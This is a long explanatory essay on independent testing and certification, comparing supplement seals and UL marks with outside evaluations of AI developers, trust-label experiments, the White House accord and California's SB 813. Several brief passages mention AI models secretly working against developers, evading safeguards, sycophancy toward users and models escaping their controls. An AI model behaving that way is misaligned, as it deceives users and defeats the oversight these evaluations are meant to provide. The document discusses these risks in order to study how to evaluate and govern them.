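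The critics are right about the pledge, because Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but Altman knew or should have known about it when he made the promise. Mowshowitz sensibly welcomes a programme that nobody forced OpenAI to start, while insisting that it does not meet the commitment.

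*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The restrictions may leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Narrow access, like black-box testing, is better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If Apollo finds no model working secretly against its developers, readers will have to ask whether the evidence was in the records Apollo could not open. Apollo was at least able to disclose the restrictions, which OpenAI's 2025 contract terms might well have prevented.

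### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

Secrecy about a tester's funding caused trouble for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for AI models. The research group Epoch AI published it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

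Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch was keeping some solutions back as an independent check. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors earlier.

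The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because OpenAI's December test used a different version of o3, more computing power and an earlier set of problems. But OpenAI's funding of the benchmark made any innocent explanation harder to believe. Good benchmarks need funding, and developers are an obvious source. The problem was letting the sponsor see the questions while hiding its identity from the people who wrote and read the test.

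Evaluators have since begun to agree on which terms to insist on. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, such as access, independence and openness about how the evaluator worked. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

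A small evaluator can cite a shared standard when a developer offers poor terms, and the standard makes reports easier to compare. If five evaluators disclose who paid, who approved the text and what they could not see, a reader will notice when a sixth doesn't. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that discloses a restriction is still bound by it. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators still work almost entirely under confidential contracts negotiated one at a time.

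### Other ways to pay and choose

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company at 2025 levels. At the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would pay for at least 16 basic audits a year, so funding need not be the obstacle.

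The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly assessor with a contract. But it couldn't make the developer work with an unfriendly one unless members had to grant access to whomever the fund sent. A company could also threaten to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate between companies and to have a protected channel for reporting interference. Rotation makes it harder for an assessor and a company to grow too close, though each new team would need time to learn how the company's systems work.

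Insurers could pay for the testing instead. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know the real risk, since a flattering report would lead it to charge too little. This looks like the neatest solution for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds. It works less well for disasters. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for research into the difference. Insurers may also exclude AI risks. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers' incentive to measure risk accurately depends on liability laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause.

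A regulator could assign evaluators by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This option has the best experimental support, though it was tested only in combination with other changes. It requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, and AI has few. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluations, and they specialise in areas such as deception or biological risks. If only two organisations can do a particular test, a lottery between them doesn't add much independence. Developers would also have to accept the assigned evaluator, which in practice means a legal duty to have an audit.

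Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors, because the evidence is so limited. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the reforms that followed Enron. The board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of careless, box-ticking audits, probably both because oversight has not cured the problem and because somebody is at last finding it.

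For AI, the overseer could copy Gujarat's repeat checks by sending a second team to redo a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. This would be cheap for a fixed set of questions but expensive for a month of open-ended investigation. The developer would also have to give the second team the same access and keep the tested version of the model available until that team had finished.

If evaluators published more evidence, outsiders could do some of the checking unpaid. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators to be honest, but not to be right about every difficult scientific question. If evaluators show their methods and evidence, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and developers will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations, and METR's November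 report on Anthropic shows how hard it is to be this transparent when the developer controls the redactions. An overseer allowed to read the full version could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic needed to hide so much of it.

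## How "tested" is advertised and understood

Most customers will never open a METR report, so they won't see any redactions in it. They see a few words that the seller chose, such as "third-party tested" on a bottle or "evaluated by independent experts" on a website. These words can give buyers a much better impression of the product than the results justify, even if the tester was free to criticise it and the product on sale matches the one in the report.

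### What the words leave out

Suppose a jar of turmeric capsules carries the claim "third-party tested for purity". A shopper can infer that somebody outside the company tested something. The claim doesn't name the laboratory or the lot, and "purity" could refer to lead, bacteria, hidden drugs or all of them. It also omits the limit used, which can determine whether a product passes, as it did for the lead in protein powders. The claim would be literally true even if the laboratory had found too much lead in the capsules.

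Buyers can ask the same questions about AI claims. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

| Question | "Third-party tested for purity" | "Externally red-teamed" | "ISO 42001 certified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | An unnamed laboratory | Unnamed outsiders | An unnamed certifier |
| What did they examine? | An unknown lot | An unknown version, with or without safeguards | How an organisation manages AI, within an unknown scope |
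| What did they look for? | Unknown contaminants | Unknown kinds of weakness | Policies, responsibilities and risk assessments |
| Against which limit? | Unknown | Usually none | A published standard |
| Did it pass? | Implied but not stated | Usually there is no pass mark | Yes |
| Where can a buyer read the result? | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps in a system card | Unknown, though the certificate has a stated scope |

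The ISO claim is the most informative because it refers to a published standard and a certifier's decision. But it describes an organisation, not its chatbot's answers.

AI developers also use general terms for very different kinds of outside work. OpenAI counts three activities as "third party assessments". In independent evaluations, outside teams test a model with their own methods. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine tests that OpenAI ran. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks with the model and fill in surveys about, for example, how much it would help a novice with biology. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which it describes as stress-testing specific safeguards.

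The third-party assessment of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was a methodology review. To find out whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, OpenAI did the retraining itself, and outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review was useful, and few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiments. But a customer who heard that third parties had assessed gpt-oss would probably assume they had tested the model.

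### How a test becomes a promise

Claims like these tend to become stronger as people repeat them. First, people can take "tested" to mean "passed". Larkmoor's competitor, whose agent failed to resist 8% of an evaluator's attacks, could truthfully advertise the agent as "independently tested against attacks". Many readers would assume the attacks had failed.

A finding about one hazard can also become a claim about safety in general. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons. The developer's sales team shortens this to "independently evaluated for safety", and a hospital manager concludes that the model's medical advice is safe.

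A company whose AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might advertise its "certified AI assistant", presenting a certified process as a certified product. Loose definitions make this easier. The glossary in Resaro's *AI Assurance Forum Report* defines a certificate of conformity as recognising that a system meets "predefined benchmarks for quality, safety, robustness, and ethical compliance". A reader who applied that definition to a management system certificate would credit the assistant with qualities that the auditor may never have tested.

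An evaluator may write twenty careful pages, which the developer summarises in a paragraph and a salesperson cuts to a line. Critics call the result safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The term means using limited or irrelevant safety work to make a product or company look safer than the evidence shows. Some sellers do this deliberately, but an honest seller can do it by summarising carelessly, and an evaluator can contribute just by lending its name.

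A METR staff member once explained that the organization did not want to safety-wash by accident. It had published a post partly to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw anything really concerning. Up to that point, METR had worked with developers under non-disclosure agreements and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Other testers, including AISI and NIST, add warnings about what their results don't show.

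Such warnings help readers, but they are in the tester's documents, and most customers read only the seller's. Supplement certifiers have more control over advertising. NSF can forbid makers to put its factory mark on bottles because they need a licence to use the mark at all. An AI evaluator usually has no mark to license, so a developer can mention the evaluator's name without one. The evaluator could instead require the developer to include an agreed sentence in any advertisement, stating which version the evaluator tested, what it tested for, and that it did not judge the product safe.

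Developers can reasonably reply that a partial test is better than none, and that publishing it is better than keeping it private. OpenAI says that outside assessors protect it from merely confirming its own beliefs, and that publishing summaries shows how their work affects its decisions. If critics called every incomplete test safety-washing, developers might test less or keep the results to themselves. A competitor that published nothing might benefit, since experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin suggest that people are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. These are good reasons to publish partial tests, but they don't justify describing the tests vaguely, because an advertisement with room for "independently evaluated" usually has room to add what was tested, such as help with biological weapons.

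### What people think a seal means

Some people think they recognise seals that don't exist. Amtivo, a certification company, showed survey takers thirteen trust marks, including three it had invented. Almost a third (31.9%) thought they recognised at least one of the fakes, and one in six said they knew what at least one of them meant. Their ratings of the real marks were plausible, which suggests that they were paying attention. However, Amtivo benefits if businesses worry about fake marks, and the fake that most people thought they recognised, a plumbing mark called UKPAS, may have reminded them of a real one. Thinking a logo looks familiar is also a smaller mistake than buying something because of it.

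People misread genuine seals too. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes 1999 research by Houston and Taylor on WebTrust, a seal for the business practices and security of online shops. The seal raised shoppers' expectations of the products, even though it did not cover them. Houston and Taylor called this the expectation gap. If Edelman is right, visitors to sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal made a similar mistake.

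Even a label that lists its criteria can mislead if readers understand its terms differently than the certifier does. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss seal with 35 criteria in four categories. Eleven indicated that the "security" category covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". The certifier uses that term for rules such as treating all users equally and not using their data to charge them different prices.

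Eight of the 12 interviewees were satisfied with the definition of "reliability", which includes keeping the service running. But some interviewees wanted to know how often an AI system gives the right answer, which the label does not cover. They worried that without accuracy figures the label could encourage "blind trust". Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each misunderstanding is, but they are enough to show that "fair" is a poor word to put on a label without an explanation.

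People seem to care whether a certificate covers a product or a process when someone points out the difference. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that for high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for its development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, the management certificate appeared to work best. So when customers mistake a certified process for a certified product, the advertisement may be more to blame than their indifference.

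*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of interviews with 15 experts and 15 laypeople, reports that the laypeople saw certification as a clear sign of trustworthiness, while the experts wanted to know how robust the process was. The experts also preferred a new check after each update. The laypeople preferred yearly checks, which could easily miss changes like those to Claude Code.

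### What a seal does to sales

A seal can increase sales whether or not buyers understand it. In one field experiment, a large seal provider randomly varied whether shoppers at an online retailer saw its seal. Over 9,098 shopping sessions, the seal made a purchase more likely. All the shoppers were visiting the same retailer, so the seal increased purchases without leading anyone to a better seller.

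Özpolat and Jank's *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* found that seals were more effective for small retailers and new shoppers, which makes sense because a newcomer to a small shop has little other information about it. An undeserved seal is therefore likely to have the most influence on the people least able to recognise it as undeserved. More than two seals could make shoppers less likely to complete a purchase. Larkmoor's five credentials might therefore put some customers off, although a purchasing department may react differently from an individual shopper.

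In an online laboratory experiment with 300 people, a widely used European seal made purchases more likely, but a less common one did not. However, familiarity is a poor guide to how strict a seal is, since TRUSTe's seal was the best known of its kind but was not strict.

Some seals make buyers more suspicious. *Why So Skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 757 participants, who became sceptical of a web seal when it seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical participants suspected the company of trying to manipulate them, mistrusted it more and felt less protected. Lins and colleagues also criticise earlier research for testing mostly reputable seals and presenting them favourably, which probably made seals in general look more effective than they are.

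This scepticism is useful if people direct it at weak seals, such as a "quality guaranteed" shield on a bottle. But someone misled by a weak seal may go on to ignore a strict one, so misleading certifiers can also harm honest ones.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

The evidence on AI labels is mixed. In a survey by Scharowski and colleagues, 302 Swiss adults rated their trust in imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100, then rated it again after learning that the systems had the Digital Trust Label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music. Because the same people gave both ratings, some may have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their second rating.

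de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, and still found that labels raised trust. Their second experiment had 232 participants, recruited mainly through social media, who read about a fictional system that screens job applicants. A label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised their belief in the system's competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the third experiment, with 846 people chosen to represent the British population, the same label raised it by only about 0.8 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, though the comparison group in that experiment read that the system had not received a label, which may have made it sound worse.

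Participants who saw the list of principles rated the system about half a point more competent than those who saw a plainer label. It is reasonable to prefer a label that states its criteria, but the list gave participants no evidence of how well the system worked, and a dishonest seller can easily print the same seven principles.

Seeing a labelled system also made people trust an unlabelled one less. That reaction would make sense if the label were strict and most good systems carried it. If few developers have applied for the label yet, the reaction would unfairly hurt careful developers who haven't.

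Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals for verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a certain property, but they also understood these seals least.

Tausch and colleagues then tested whether verification increased trust in an automated adviser. They asked 520 people in an online study to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much an adviser should invest. One group had an automated adviser with no quality check. A second had one with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser. Average investments were about €52,000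 with the unchecked automated adviser, €54,000 with the certified one and €56,000 with the mathematically proven one. Neither the investments nor the trust ratings differed significantly between these three groups.

Participants with the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Evaluators want buyers to see this kind of warning, but it may have cancelled the effect of the certificate. The warning can't explain why the proof also failed to raise trust, because that group read that the adviser was guaranteed to work correctly. The proof did make people feel that they understood the adviser better. The experiment used imaginary money and a modest sample, so it could also have missed a small effect on investment.

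*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) offers another explanation for the conflicting results: labels work best on systems that people already find moderately trustworthy. It takes this idea from research on a "trust tipping point". In Tausch and colleagues' version of the theory, labels work only below a certain level of trust. The existing experiments can't easily test either version, because they also differ in their labels, explanations and tasks. The explanation that comes with a label may matter as much as the label itself.

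### Do labels improve judgement?

These experiments measured people's trust in an AI system without testing whether that trust was deserved. This matters because a label can greatly increase trust without helping anyone choose between AI systems.

Suppose that half of all AI systems are sound and half are unsound, and that people rely on 60% of each group. They make the right decision about 60% of the sound systems and 40% of the unsound ones, or 50% overall. If every system then gets a label and people rely on 80% of each group, they will be right about 80% of the sound systems and 20% of the unsound ones, still 50% overall. If the label instead appears on 80% of the sound systems and 40% of the unsound ones, people who rely on all the labelled systems and no others will be right 70% of the time.

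People's stated trust can also change more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants on an AI system that was sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its users. Warnings about the sycophancy lowered trust by less than 0.2 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would use the system again, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A simple notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect. A seal that raises trust ratings by a few points may similarly do little to change people's behaviour.

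OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a certification experiment that measured some decisions made by 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, people trusted a certified one about 11% more than an uncertified one and were slightly less vigilant with it. Afterwards, they judged the system mainly by how reliable it had been, and they were more disappointed by poor performance if it was certified.

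Certification also made participants more likely to follow correct advice, especially from unreliable systems. This could reflect better judgement or a greater willingness to follow any advice. To tell which, readers would need to know how often participants rejected wrong advice, which OwnYourAI's summary doesn't report.

The participants could correct their first impressions because they saw how the system performed. Tausch and colleagues likewise found that news of a gain or loss affected trust much more than a certificate or proof did. Buyers get no such feedback on a credence quality, so false confidence from a badge could last for years.

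The best evidence that a label can improve decisions comes from a simulated market in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, alone or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. One group knew nothing about the individual systems, while another saw each system's accuracy score. The score did not cover a system's training data, which also affected its quality by changing how well it would handle new cases.

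Without scores, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned only slowly from experience. Scores improved their judgement, since they handed over about as many tasks as before but chose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

Another group, in the market with the most bad systems, saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data. They avoided the bad systems, but even with the extra information they were too reluctant to rely on the good ones. The good systems were right 90% of the time, but the group handed over only about 58% of the tasks and lost about 20% compared with handing over everything.

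These results are encouraging for labels that give a simple score, like the Nutri-Score on European food, although Erlei and colleagues did not compare scores with a plain pass mark. Their market was also unusual in that every system displayed its score and every score was accurate. In a voluntary market, the developers with the worst scores can choose not to show them.

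## Which sellers take part and what draws in the rest

A mark may let a seller charge more, or reach customers who refuse untested products. The seller has to weigh this against the fees, the delay and the risk of a bad result.

### When applying pays

Suppose a seal would bring a supplement maker V dollars a year in extra profit, applying costs F dollars a year, and the maker's chance of passing is q. If the certifier keeps failures private, a maker that fails loses only the fee, so applying pays on average when qV > F.

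If the fee is $20,000, a careful maker with a 90% chance of passing will apply if the seal is worth more than about $22,000. A careless maker with a 30% chance will apply only if it is worth more than about $67,000. If the seal is worth $40,000, the fee alone keeps careless makers out. But if a big retailer starts requiring the seal, raising its value to $200,000, careless makers will apply too, and 30% of them will get it. More products then go through testing, but the seal becomes a weaker sign of a careful maker, so the quality of the test matters more.

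Publishing failures would discourage careless makers. If a public failure cost $100,000 in lost sales, a careless maker would apply only if the seal were worth more than $300,000. A careful maker's threshold would also rise, to about $33,000, so the certifier would lose some careful applicants.

Delaying a launch for testing can cost a seller more than the testing fee. If a protein powder earns $50,000 a month, holding it back for two months of tests costs its maker $100,000. For a frontier AI developer, a few weeks' delay could easily cost more than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit. Outside investigations can also be expensive for the tester. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

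### How many supplements carry a strict seal

Nobody knows exactly how many supplements are on sale in the United States, since makers don't have to register them. In 2019 the FDA's commissioner put the number at more than 50,000, and possibly 80,000 or more. USP lists a few hundred verified products, and NSF and Informed Sport probably add a few thousand, some of which are different flavours of the same product. If between 2,000 and 5,000 products carry a strict seal, they make up roughly 2.5% to 10% of the market. The share would be lower if the market is larger than the FDA thought.

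Studies of individual products suggest a similarly low share. Only one of the 12 vitamin D manufacturers in LeBlanc's study had USP verification, and none of the 104 products that Crawford's team bought had a recognised certifier's seal, though many came from categories with a poor reputation. The share of bottles sold with a seal is probably higher than the share of products with one, because some very large brands, such as Nature Made, have USP verification for part of their range.

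### What CVS and Amazon require

A large retailer can get makers to have their products tested by refusing to stock untested ones. In 2017 the pharmacy chain CVS announced that every vitamin and supplement it sold would need outside testing by the end of 2019. CVS Health's *CVS Pharmacy Launches 'Tested to Be Trusted' Program for Vitamins and Supplements* (2019) reports that the company finished six months early, after 1,400 products from 152 brands had completed testing.

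Supplement makers could meet CVS's testing rule with NSF certification, USP verification, or a testing programme that CVS ran through NSF and the laboratory company Eurofins. The CVS programme checked the listed ingredients and their amounts, and looked for harmful levels of certain contaminants. It did not test whether the supplements worked (Ducharme, 2019, *CVS Will Only Sell Supplements That Have Been Third-Party Tested for Safety*).

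About 7% of the products, or roughly 100, failed. CVS did not remove all of them, because a maker could correct the label instead. That is reasonable for a tablet with 400 milligrams of magnesium instead of the labeled 500, since the buyer then knows the dose. CVS did not say how many products it removed or how many failed because of contaminants.

The failure rate is far lower than in most of the independent studies, but this doesn't show that CVS's test was lenient. CVS had already chosen these brands for its shelves, and their makers had up to two years to prepare. The figure may also leave out products that makers withdrew to avoid the test. Even so, the testing found faults in about 100 products that CVS was selling or about to sell.

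Amazon, which sells far more supplements than CVS, at first accepted certificates of analysis from sellers. Since 2024 its policy has required an Amazon-approved testing company, such as NSF, to check the product and report to Amazon directly. The check covers good manufacturing practice, the label's claims and contaminants. Sellers can no longer edit or forge the document, though they still choose the tester from Amazon's list.

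Amazon's rule has evidently not kept all bad products off its site, since a working check of label claims should have stopped the 12 brands of gummies in which NOW found almost no vitamin C. Amazon has to enforce its rule on a constantly changing set of sellers, whereas CVS had only 152 brands to deal with.

### How the UL mark became common

For electrical goods, the pressure came from insurers, a stronger source than retailers. In 1893, the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, where insurers feared a fire. With their support, he opened a testing laboratory the next year that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers wanted accurate results because they paid when a badly made product burned down a building.

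The mark then spread because local inspectors began to look for it when they checked wiring against electrical codes, and many retailers preferred not to stock goods without it. Federal workplace rules later gave employers a legal reason to buy marked goods too, by requiring that many kinds of electrical equipment be certified by approved laboratories. A lamp maker may be free to sell a lamp without the mark in many places, but would have trouble finding a shop to stock it.

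Supplements have no equally motivated insurer. After a fire leads to a claim, an investigator can often trace it to a faulty product. A customer who takes weak vitamin C for five years probably never notices, and one who gets a little lead from protein powder could hardly prove where it came from. AI falls in between, because a business can document a wrong refund or a leaked file, but not every harm a model contributes to.

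### Which AI developers let testers in

By late 2026, the largest American AI developers had all accepted some outside examination, though the kinds varied widely. The table gives only some examples, since developers don't have to announce private tests.

| Developer | Outside examination | Signed the White House accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR staff with employee-like access; tests by AISI | Yes |
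| OpenAI | Four embedded assessors with narrower access; tests by AISI | Yes |
| Google | METR's report on four companies | Yes |
| Meta | METR's report on four companies | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | External auditor promised by 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia | External auditor promised by 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft and Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations | No |

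A company's absence from the accord doesn't prove that it refuses testers. Outsiders can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission, including models from Chinese developers that did not sign. But they need an invitation to examine how a developer trains and uses its unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than their competitors in allowing this.

### Corporate and government buyers

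Corporate customers have probably done more than anyone to spread management certificates. The think tank CEPA calls one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, AI's first global trust mark. It says Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertise the certification, which reassures customers that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI.

Purchasing departments like certificates because they can check for one in a minute. But if all the leading suppliers have the same certificate, it can't help a customer choose between them. It can still distinguish them from smaller suppliers, but CEPA notes that small companies may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors, so a careful start-up may lack the certificate only because it can't afford the process.

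Buyers could ask for tests of the product instead. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly retests of the AI agent, with a SOC 2 examination, an audit of a service company's controls, such as those for data security. Many corporate customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the joint offering could make testing AI agents part of an existing routine. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in demand for it.

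Governments can use their purchasing in the same way. California has told AI companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of frontier AI in their contracts, most strictly in fields such as health and defence. A contract can bind a company that no audit law covers, and officials can change the terms at the next purchase. But the company might test only the product it sells to the government.

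### What insurers could do

An insurer could follow UL's example by charging less for AI products that pass a demanding test, or by refusing to cover those that don't. To set the discount, it would need to know how much the test reduces losses. Fire insurers could learn this from thousands of fires, but AI insurers have few claims to study, and the products change quickly.

Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude these risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to have explicit cover for them. The second proposal might do more to encourage testing, because a developer that must find an insurer has a reason to show the insurer good evidence.

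Lawsuits may increase demand for insurance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Insurers will find such harm hard to price until courts settle who pays for it.

### The EU Code of Practice

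The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other developers have to show it in some other way. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

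The Code requires outside tests for models that could pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. A developer may skip the test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable because evaluators are scarce, but it becomes a loophole if developers offer terms that good evaluators won't accept.

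The Code probably gives developers a stronger reason to take part than a seal does, because those that stay out still have the same legal duties. But it is vague about how much access evaluators should get.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

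- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for the technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

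Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Desai points out that it also leaves open who may do an assessment, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

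Another weakness of the third layer is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with modest controls that work could get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The auditor also reports to the company's board, so customers may never see the findings.

The accord may change little for companies that already worked with outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord, although they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. The accord matters more for SpaceX and Nvidia, which METR's report on four companies did not cover. If either hires a demanding auditor and lets it publish, the accord will have drawn in a developer that might otherwise have stayed out.

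### Legal protection for certified developers

A government could also reward testing with protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of a California bill with this aim. Under that version, a court would presume that a developer certified by an approved private body had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still rebut that presumption and win by proving that the developer had been careless.

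Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, and certification halves that chance. This legal protection saves it $2.5 million on average, several times the estimated cost of a basic audit. But a careless developer with a 20% chance of losing would save $10 million. The protection is therefore worth most to the developers who least deserve it, which is a strong form of adverse selection. It would do harm unless the certifier could reliably turn those developers away.

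Governor Newsom signed a heavily amended SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law now requires California to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. These organisations may assess an AI system against state law or an advanced safety standard. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. StateScoop's account of the two laws mentions no protection from lawsuits, so developers would be unwise to count on any.

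News reports differ on whether California's scheme is compulsory. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that it is, while Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* calls it voluntary. "Voluntary" fits SB 813 better, because the duty to certify verifiers falls on the state. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

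The software industry group BSA opposed the bill. It argued that a separate California scheme was premature, that the bill did too little to ensure verifiers were competent, and that the state should build on international standards. The concern about competence is serious because a state certificate could give a weak verifier more credibility than it deserves.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

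Voluntary schemes can start sooner than government ones. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors within seven weeks of the accord. SB 813 was before a Senate committee in May 2025, and the state may not certify its first verifiers until 2028. The FDA took thirteen years to write its GMP rule for supplements. Private certifiers can also revise their standards easily, as NSF does when sports organisations ban another drug. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and most AI expertise is in private hands.

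These are good arguments against writing the details of a test into a statute, but weaker arguments against requiring testing. A law could require an audit and let a specialist body update the method. Voluntary schemes also move quickly partly because companies agree to less. The accord could be finished in a few weeks because it did not define an independent auditor.

The main argument for making testing compulsory is that the worst sellers stay out of voluntary schemes. A maker who deliberately puts sildenafil into a herbal pill will not send it to a laboratory that tests for sildenafil. CVS's rule provides some of the best evidence that required testing finds problems that voluntary testing misses, although it applied only to sellers who wanted CVS's business. In AI, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between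 developers will reduce the risks.

Yet compulsory testing can be useless if sellers control the testers. Plants in Gujarat had to be audited, but the auditors they chose and paid missed most of the violations. American cannabis producers have to test their products, but they can look for a laboratory that gives generous results. Both cases suggest that a law requiring companies to hire an auditor will achieve little without rules on who chooses the auditor and who repeats the measurements. Mandatory testing can also drive out small companies, so Desai wants requirements that match the risk.

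Whether to make testing compulsory should depend partly on who is harmed when a product fails. A bank has good reason to demand proof that a chatbot won't reveal its clients' details, and can switch to another developer if it is refused. It has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the developer's unreleased models can't escape their controls, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Pressure from buyers will therefore tend to produce tests for risks to the buyers themselves, and the case for requiring tests is strongest where the danger is to others.

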